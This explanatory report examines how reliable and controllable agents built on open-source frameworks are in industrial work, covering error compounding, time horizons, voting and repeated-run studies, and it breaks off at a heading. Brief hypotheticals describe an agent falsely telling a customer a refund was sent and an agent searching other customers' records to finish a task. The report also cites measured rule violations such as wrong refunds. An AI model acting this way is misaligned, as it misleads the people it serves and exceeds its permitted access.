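# The Reliability and Controllability of Open-Source AI Agent Frameworks in Industrial Use

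## What agent frameworks do and what industry requires of them

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a database search, an email sender or a payment service. Developers can write the code around the model themselves, but many use an agent framework, which is reusable software for building agents. The best-known frameworks are open source, so anyone may read, use and change the code.

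Companies want to know whether an agent built on an open-source framework is reliable enough for industrial work, and whether people can control it without approving each action. This is hard to determine, partly because a finished agent combines the model, the framework, and the code and instructions that a company's own developers add. When a run goes wrong, any of these may be the cause.

### A refund, step by step

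Suppose a customer writes to a shop that an $80 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's developer has chosen a model, written instructions for it and connected it to three tools. The first looks up orders, the second fetches the refund policy, and the third returns money to a customer's card.

The framework puts the instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, here the order lookup and the order number, because it cannot open the order database itself. The framework runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation (delivered nine days ago, $80, paid by card) and sends the longer text back to the model. On the second pass the model requests the refund policy, which allows a full refund for damaged goods within 30 days. On the third it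 requests a refund of $80. The framework runs the payment tool, which sends the money from the shop's account, and adds a confirmation to the conversation. On the fourth pass the model writes a reply to the customer and requests no tool, so the loop ends. The full record of a run's decisions, actions and results, in order, is called its trajectory.

In *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*, Runkle (2025) describes a loop in which the model returns either tool calls, which the framework executes, or a final answer, which the framework passes on. The work therefore ends when the model returns a final answer, whether or not the task is complete. If the model writes "your refund is on its way" without calling the payment tool, the basic loop ends normally and no money is sent. Developers who want to catch such errors have to add a check.

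The model determines whether a cracked kettle counts as damaged goods, which tool to call next, how much to pay and when to finish. The framework runs the loop and, among other things, manages state and approvals. State is the conversation and other data that a run has built up. LangGraph, one of the frameworks that Runkle describes, saves state automatically, and a run can resume from a saved copy (a checkpoint) after a server restart or after an approval that took days. A developer can also have the framework pause before a tool call so that a clerk sees the $80 request and approves, edits or rejects it. With the same model and framework but no pause, the run is fully automated, meaning that its actions take effect without a person approving them.

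Frameworks also coordinate several agents. Microsoft offers ready-made patterns in which agents work one after another, work in parallel, hand a task to a specialist, talk in a group, or take orders from a manager agent. A larger shop might have one agent sort the mail and pass refund requests to a second agent, the only one with access to the payment tool.

The framework leaves much to the developer. For example, the developer's own code determines whether a payment tool refuses a sum above the purchase price, or pays twice when the model calls it twice. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of an agent framework, and defines it as reusable infrastructure that gives developers abstractions and runtime support for orchestrating workflows, managing state, integrating tools and controlling execution. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM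 Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider term, the harness, for the parts of a running agent that surround the model and build its context, call tools, track state, and schedule checks and recovery. The framework is only one part of the harness. Two companies can therefore run the same model on the same framework and get agents of very different quality, and an experiment on either agent measures the model, framework and local code together.

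### The main frameworks and their status

LangChain and LangGraph come from the same company, also called LangChain. The LangChain framework offers the standard loop ready-made. LangGraph works at a lower level and lets a developer lay out a run as a graph of steps. LangChain's agents run on top of LangGraph. Both frameworks reached version 1.0 in October 2025, and the company promised no breaking changes before 2.0. LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026), released on 20 November, was the twenty-fourth update to version 1.2 since May. Such frequent updates suggest that the project is actively maintained, but a company that tests its agent on one version will often see the next within days.

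CrewAI's *Fast and Flexible Multi-Agent Automation Framework* lets developers use "crews", which are teams of agents that have assigned roles and delegate work among themselves, and "flows", in which ordinary code determines the execution path. CrewAI (2026) was still publishing new versions in late August.

AutoGen, from Microsoft, builds on dialogue between agents. According to the *AutoGen* README, the framework is in "maintenance mode", will get no new features and is "community managed". VentureBeat had earlier reported Microsoft's assurance that bug fixes and security patches would continue. Together these statements leave it unclear who would repair a security hole, and a company that still runs AutoGen should find out. Microsoft directs new users to the successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, which combines ideas from AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft library for business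 software. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April with a commitment to long-term support.

MetaGPT imitates a software company. Its agents play product manager, architect, project manager and engineer, and turn a one-line requirement into documents and code. Its latest packaged release is 0.8.2, and the newest item in its news list dates from February 2025. Its makers now promote a commercial product, Atoms, so the open-source framework looks dormant.

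OpenClaw is a borderline case of an agent framework, because it is a finished assistant that runs on the user's own machine and works through the user's apps. In 2026 OpenClaw became a US non-profit foundation that commits to keeping the code open. Its founder has since joined OpenAI but still makes the technical decisions. Microsoft has built Scout, a product for businesses, on OpenClaw's code.

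Zhu and colleagues studied LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT because these had the most GitHub stars among the projects that met their definition. AutoGen gets no new features, and apparently neither does MetaGPT. That is a nuisance for a web shop, but a factory that expects its control equipment to last twenty years would have to plan for it from the start.

### Fixed workflows and agents that plan for themselves

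The shop could also handle refunds without giving the model so much freedom. In a fixed workflow, the developer sets the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in individual steps. LangChain gives nearly the same example, in which a model sorts an incoming question by type and code sends it down the branch for prices, refunds or returns. On the refund branch, code could then look up the order, compare the delivery date with the 30-day limit, send any refund over $200 to a clerk and pay the rest. The code would call the model again only to write the reply.

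LangChain's *Workflows and Agents* takes its wording for this distinction from the AI company Anthropic: workflows follow predefined code paths, while in agents the model directs its own process and tool use. In the workflow, a model that misreads the email sends it down the wrong branch, but the date check still applies to any payment. In the agent, the same model chooses whether to look at the date at all, so a wrong judgement can also skip that check. Each extra pass through the loop adds another chance of a wrong choice, so a longer task is more likely to include one.

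A fixed workflow can handle only the cases its branches cover. A customer who wants to keep the cracked kettle for half the price, and who has also moved house, fits none of them, so the workflow stops or passes the case to a person. The reason to use an agent is that it could try to resolve such a case.

Most real systems combine steps chosen by the model with steps fixed in code. Microsoft describes a range from an agent that picks every step to plain code, and a developer can choose a different point on that range for each step. When the model chooses the steps, human approval is attached to particular tools and is requested whenever the model calls one. In a workflow, the developer puts the approval at a set point that every case must pass. Microsoft advises developers to write an ordinary function instead of an agent wherever a function can do the job. LangGraph, CrewAI and Microsoft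 Agent Framework all support both styles, so knowing that a company uses LangGraph gives very little indication of how much its model is free to do.

### Two meanings of "industrial"

In one sense, industrial work means handling thousands of routine business cases a day, such as refunds, invoices and customer onboarding. A single failure usually does little harm and people can often repair it, but the failures add up. A shop that processes 10,000 refunds a day with a 1% failure rate makes 100 mistakes that someone has to find.

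In the other sense, industry means physical plant, such as a furnace, a chemical reactor or a robot cell. Here one failure can injure people or wreck equipment, and no later correction can undo the damage. Halting a reactor at the wrong moment can also be dangerous, whereas halting a refund run only makes a customer wait until morning.

The two senses are easy to confuse because industrial companies also do plenty of office work. The OpenClaw foundation lists Siemens, Cadence, Synopsys and Dassault Systèmes among companies building AI engineers on NemoClaw, Nvidia's package for running OpenClaw. The work it describes is chip verification and simulation, where an error can be expensive but the agent does not operate a machine. Evidence from such projects, or from banks and web shops, does not by itself show how an agent would perform when controlling a plant.

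### Reliability, safety and controllability

Wang and colleagues describe agent failures using terms that predate language models. The terms come from dependable computing, the branch of computer engineering that studies when people can justifiably trust a system. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of the system's specification. For example, a shop might shorten its refund period from 60 days to 30 while its policy tool still returns the old page, which is the fault. The error is the "60 days" that is now in the agent's conversation. The failure occurs when the agent refunds a kettle delivered 45 days ago. If the payment tool rejects every refund after 30 days, the error remains but this failure doesn't happen.

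A specification in Wang and colleagues' sense has four parts: the outcome the task should reach, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. This allows finer verdicts than "succeeded" or "failed". An agent that gets the customer the right $80 by searching through other customers' records has completed the task without complying with policy. It would still have a higher plain success rate than an agent that cannot find the order and passes the case to a clerk. The second agent has not completed the task, but it has terminated safely if the specification allows for that.

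Reliability, strictly, is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Research on agents often uses the word more broadly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency, or whether the system behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under identical conditions;
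- robustness, or whether it degrades gracefully when conditions change;
- predictability, or whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

They treat all four as independent of capability, so a modest system can still be very reliable within its limits. Wang and colleagues would call all four together dependability and keep "reliability" for completing the task. The narrower usage is clearer because safety and reliability can conflict. For example, stopping a run may keep it safe but prevent it from finishing.

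Averages can also hide serious safety failures. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does, where the maximum severity is 1. An agent that broke a rule in one refund out of a hundred, each time with maximum severity, would score an excellent 0.99, even though those violations could ruin the shop. They therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any worsening of it as violating a hard constraint.

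Controllability is the ability of people to limit, stop, correct and undo what a running agent does. It is separate from reliability, since an agent that fails half the time is still controllable if a clerk must approve every action, and one that almost never fails may offer no way to halt it when it does. In the refund example, a cap on the payment tool limits the agent, a halt before the third pass stops it, and a clerk corrects it by changing $800 to $80. Undoing the refund is harder because the payment is a side effect, a change that an action makes outside the agent. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to its earlier state but does not recover the money from the customer.

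### What the safety integrity levels measure

Engineers already have limits on how often a protective system in a physical plant may fail. These limits are set by IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The standard covers safety functions, which are actions that bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, such as closing the fuel valve when a burner's flame goes out. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range of dangerous-failure rates.

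The measure depends on how often the plant needs the function. In low-demand operation, where the plant needs it no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability that the function fails dangerously when called on. In high-demand or continuous operation, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one.

| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
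|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The upper limit for SIL 1 in continuous operation is one dangerous failure in about 11 years, and for SIL 4 it is one in more than 11,000 years. Aviation uses figures of the same order. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

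An agent's failure rate can be compared with these bands only in numerical size. An agent that completes 99 refunds out of 100 fails at a rate of 10⁻², the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in the low-demand column. But the bands apply to dangerous failures of one narrow protective function, whereas most failed refunds endanger nobody, and a run that counts as a success may include a harmful action. A low failure rate is also not enough to earn a SIL, because the standard sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and verify the system, including its software.

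The SIL scale is still useful, above all for judging how much testing a reliability claim requires. If a tester runs an agent n times on independent, representative tasks and sees no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After a hundred failure-free runs, that limit is about 3%. To show a rate below 10⁻⁴, the upper limit of the SIL 4 band for low demand, the tester would need about 30,000 failure-free runs.

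## Theory: how small errors add up over many steps

The refund for the cracked kettle took four passes through the loop. Suppose the model has a 99% chance of getting each pass right, a mistake on one pass doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, and nobody corrects mistakes. The chance that all four passes go right is then 0.99⁴, or about 96%. A shop with 10,000 such refunds a day would get almost 400 of them wrong.

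### The basic formula

The per-step success rate, p, is the probability that the agent does one step correctly. Under the same assumptions, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the probability of success is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000.

The same formula gives the longest task an agent can do at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ = s and solving for n gives n = ln s / ln p. At p = 0.99, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. The limit drops to 22 steps for 80% success and to one step for 99%.

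| Per-step success rate p | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.01% | 7 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Cutting the per-step error rate tenfold lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%, though the same gain would look trivial on an ordinary benchmark.

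The last two columns differ by a factor of 69 in every row, because dividing the 99% length by the 50% length cancels ln p and leaves ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 1/69. An agent that completes long tasks half the time can therefore complete only much shorter ones at the reliability most businesses would want. To finish 100-step tasks 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one error in 10,000 steps. Testers would need about 300 failure-free runs to demonstrate that 99% success rate, by the same 3/n rule that gave 30,000 for SIL 4.

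### From steps to hours

Steps are an awkward unit because one pass through the loop may fetch an order and another may write a whole program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times paid specialists on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives an 80% chance. A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, since the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

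The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 50% estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks, presumably because the new model's 50% horizon was in that range. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. METR published its next round of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI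 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this round adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple interpretation of METR's earlier data. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length h, the half-life. The agent then completes a task of length t with probability 2 to the power −t/h. This is pⁿ again with minutes in place of steps, and h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be about a third of h, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32, and the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of h. An agent with a half-life of five hours could do 97-minute tasks at 80% reliability, but only four-minute tasks at 99%.

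Some later measurements fit a constant failure rate badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original time horizons for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. METR (2026) later fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but a correction of that size would not close the gap.

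OpenAI's records of its own research work show a similar pattern. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and the second figure would be about 21%.

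In both cases success falls more slowly with length than the half-life formula predicts, probably because tasks of equal length are not equally hard for an agent. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. The outcome therefore depends more on the task than on chance during the run. As tasks grow longer, the successes come increasingly from the kinds of work the agent is good at, so the curve flattens.

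A company that gives an agent one kind of task may therefore find it nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and an average over many kinds of task doesn't reliably predict which it will be. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was about as hard for a model as a 3-minute one, so the chance of failure per minute cannot be constant over that range.

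For industrial use, the poor fit matters most at high reliability. From the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, the half-life formula predicts a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. METR instead fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. Extending such a curve through the model's two measured horizons gives about 7 seconds. Neither estimate is very trustworthy. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate.

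That growth rate is the most reliable part of METR's results. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the spread between people. This uncertainty is a problem for a company deciding what to hand to an agent today, because it needs to know the current horizon more than the growth rate.

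Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by software. Naam estimates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Both figures are far below METR's 4 hours, partly because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the material, and someone who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. But Naam puts the gap between benchmark-based projections for current models and these internal figures at more than thirtyfold, which is too large for the difference in timing alone to explain.

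None of these figures isolates the effect of an agent framework. METR picks a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, to suit each model and fixes spurious failures before the main runs. Its time horizons therefore describe models in well-tuned harnesses, and a company's first attempt on LangGraph or CrewAI may not be as well tuned.

### Catching and repairing errors

So far, we have assumed that a single error ruins the whole run. If the agent, or code around it, catches and repairs a share r of errors before they do harm, a step fails only when the model makes an error, with probability 1 − p, and that error is not repaired, with probability 1 − r. The failure rate per step therefore falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r).

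With p = 0.99 and 100 steps, catching half of all errors raises the success rate from 37% to 61%. Catching nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors. To reach 99%, the checks must catch 99 errors in 100. In principle, good checks can replace a much better model, and they are the main way a harness could make an agent more reliable.

How quickly errors add up depends on r, which varies with the kind of error. If the agent requests $800 for an $80 kettle, a payment tool that compares the sum with the purchase price will reject the request, and the agent can try again. The same tool cannot detect that the model mistook a scratched kettle for a cracked one. The errors that get past one check are mostly errors it cannot detect, so a second check of the same kind adds little. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors catch 99% together only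 if they fail independently. Checks also need to run before the shop sends the money, because detecting a mistake afterwards does not recover the payment.

Agents sometimes correct themselves, for example after a tool returns an error message. Asking a model to review its own answer is a weaker check. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without evidence from outside the model. An agent handling a refund could get such evidence from the order database, but if it only rereads the conversation, it may repeat its first mistake.

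Checks can also stop correct steps by mistake. If this happens to 1% of correct steps, about 63% of 100-step runs will have at least one false alarm. If each alarm goes to a clerk, most 100-step runs are no longer fully automated.

### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes error correction much further. The researchers, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier research, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew. The formula pⁿ predicts roughly this result, since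 an error rate of even one in 1,000 moves makes a million correct moves in a row all but impossible.

Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle into single moves and called the model separately for each. Each call included the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which code passed to the next call. The model never had to process a long history, which tends to make a model's output less reliable.

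For each move, the system sampled several answers and accepted the first one to lead every rival by k votes. The chance that this picks the right answer has a simple formula in the worst case, where the model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap all the right and wrong votes. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Since this is true of every such pair, it gives the overall odds in favour of the right answer. As a probability, each step succeeds with

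1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and a task of n steps succeeds with this number to the power n.

At p = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds of a correct decision to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. The puzzle has over a million moves, so a run contains about one wrong decision on average and succeeds only 34% of the time. With a lead of four, the odds per move are about 96 million to 1 and the whole run succeeds 99% of the time, while the average number of votes per move rises only from about 3.1 to 4.1. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per step.

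The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model with an error rate on the order of one move in 1,000. If the rate were exactly one in 1,000, requiring a lead of three votes would give a 99.9% chance of completing the whole task without an error. They set the required lead, k, to three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

This result depends on each step being small. If one call had to produce many moves, two votes would agree only when their entire sequences matched, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

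The million-step run is good evidence that code around a model can supply reliability that the model lacks. It is much weaker evidence about agents that plan their own work, because the researchers supplied the strategy and code determined each next call, making the system an extreme form of fixed workflow.

### When errors are not independent

Voting removes only those errors that differ from one call to the next. If the refund policy tool returns an outdated page, every call will return "60 days" and the vote will be unanimous but wrong. Voting can also make a step less reliable. If the model is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. One such step in a run of a million would cut the chance of overall success to 23% or less.

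Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors of this kind. In a trial before the main run, they gave the model the same 10,000 moves twice, and it got none wrong both times. In the main run, however, a few moves were far more error-prone than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially among long or badly formatted answers. The system therefore discarded such answers instead of repairing them, which reduced the shared errors. The researchers warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

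In an ordinary agent, the steps also depend on one another, because each pass reads the conversation so far. A misread email on the first pass can spoil everything after it, and a model's own earlier errors can make new ones more likely. But dependence between errors can also raise the success rate. Suppose half of all runs have an error rate of 2% per step and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if every run had a 1% error rate, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would probably have failed anyway. In METR's results, GPT-5 always solved many tasks and never solved many others, which suggests that error rates vary in a similar way between tasks.

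A harder problem for businesses is that few of their tasks resemble the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has a known strategy, its state fits into a few lines, and under that strategy each position has exactly one correct next move. Some parts of handling a refund come close, such as copying the order number out of an email, but deciding whether a dent counts as damage does not. Two good replies to a customer will also rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would make errors too. They also let models split up a task themselves, with promising results on the multiplication of large numbers, though that is very different from customer service. Finally, the vote has to settle on an action before the agent does anything outside itself, so that five calls that each propose a refund lead to only one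 payment.

METR excludes tasks that can easily be split into independent pieces. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried. The million-step run therefore does not show that METR's horizons could be extended in the same way. For some work, nobody knows how to write the check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

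The formula pⁿ is best used as a null model, which gives the success rate an agent would have if errors were independent and nobody repaired them. A developer can measure p on single steps and compare pⁿ with the success rate of complete runs. If the actual rate is higher, the agent is probably recovering from errors, or its errors cluster in a few runs. If it is lower, errors probably lead to further errors, or the later steps are harder. No established theory predicts which of these a given agent will show. Chen and colleagues list as open problems whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks, and how much of an agent's ability to complete them comes from the model and how much from the harness.

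## Experiments that repeat and disturb the same task

Researchers run the same task several times because an ordinary success rate does not show whether an agent always fails on certain cases or could fail on any of them. A refund agent with an 80% success rate might handle most kinds of refund correctly every time but always fail on a few, such as orders that two people paid for together. A shop could identify those kinds and send them to a clerk. It could not do this if the agent instead had an 80% chance of success on every refund, because any customer might get the wrong result. Some researchers also reword the instructions or make the tools fail.

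### Counting repeated attempts

When an agent makes k independent attempts at a task, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. For the erratic agent, whose p is 0.8, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%.

| Agent | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
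|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always right on 80% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Every agent that averages 80% has a pass^5 between these two values, and its pass^5 is higher the more its failures cluster in particular tasks.

pass@k suits work in which someone can pick out the good attempt, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Refunds do not work like that, because the first attempt already pays out the money. What the shop needs to know is whether five customers with the same complaint would all get the right treatment, and pass^k is the closer measure of that. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers.

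### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, and it succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

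The protocol called for five runs of each task. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off deliberate randomness, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They then disturbed the tasks in three ways:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, complete with typos and abbreviations.
- Software renamed and reformatted the data that tools returned, for example by changing "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".
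- Software injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the record of the run for broken rules.

Their main measure of repeatability is outcome consistency, which is (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Five failures also score 1, which keeps the measure separate from accuracy. With so few runs, some tasks will have similar outcomes by chance, which raises the score a little. If a coin toss decided each run, the agent would average 0.2.

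Two further measures of consistency compare an agent's actions and its resource use across repeated runs. Robustness is the accuracy on disturbed tasks divided by the accuracy on undisturbed ones, capped at 1. Predictability is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability.

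### What improved and what did not

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability only slightly. The team's dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists accuracies from 17% to 80% but reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this difference comes from how reliability is scored. An agent that fails five tasks out of six still scores 0.69, because it fails consistently and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the overall score.

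Outcome consistency improved less than accuracy did. On the airline tasks, accuracy rose from 60.3% in *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. The protocol specifies five runs per task, but these figures fit three, since 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs of 26 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 had the same outcome every time on 21 tasks and mixed outcomes on five. It solved 18 or 19 tasks on all three runs, which gives a pass^3 of about 70%. An agent with a 79.5% chance of solving every task would have had a pass^3 of 50%. GPT-5.5's failures therefore clustered in particular tasks, as GPT-5's did in METR's measurements. With 26 tasks, each task is worth almost 4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

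A weak model can also be consistent. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.761 for outcome consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean) with an accuracy of only 20.5%, because it usually failed. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

Agents were less consistent on GAIA's open-ended questions. GPT-5.5's combined consistency score was 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA (*Agent: GPT-5.5*). Google's models are a partial exception to the slow progress. Their outcome consistency on GAIA rose from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (*Provider: Google*). Some of that gain follows automatically from higher accuracy, since a model that solves nearly every task has few left on which its results can vary.

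Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA. An auditor may therefore have no standard run to compare with today's refund run, even when the customer gets the right sum each time.

Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed, but they probably faced far fewer failures than the 20% figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about one fault in ten remains after all three retries, so the agent would see a failure on about 2% of its calls. The result shows that agents cope with occasional faults when other software handles most of them.

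Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost a third of its accuracy on GAIA when the questions were paraphrased, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%. Accuracy fell less on the airline tasks, probably because the agent has only a few tools there and still picks the right one after a slight misreading. On an open-ended question, a similar misreading can lead it to run a different search.

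Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to those that fail, did not improve on GAIA, where it fell from 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A shop that wants to send only doubtful refunds to a clerk needs discrimination. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every refund and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help the shop choose which refunds to check.

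Agents also became much better at following rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of the airline tasks, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. GPT-4o judged the violations, and it is weaker than many of the models it graded, so these rates depend on how well it did so. A violation rate of several percent would still be hard to accept in a fully automated refund system, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need to be more reliable when nobody reviews their actions.

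The dashboard includes no models newer than those in the paper, and its makers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so it cannot show whether later models are more consistent.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

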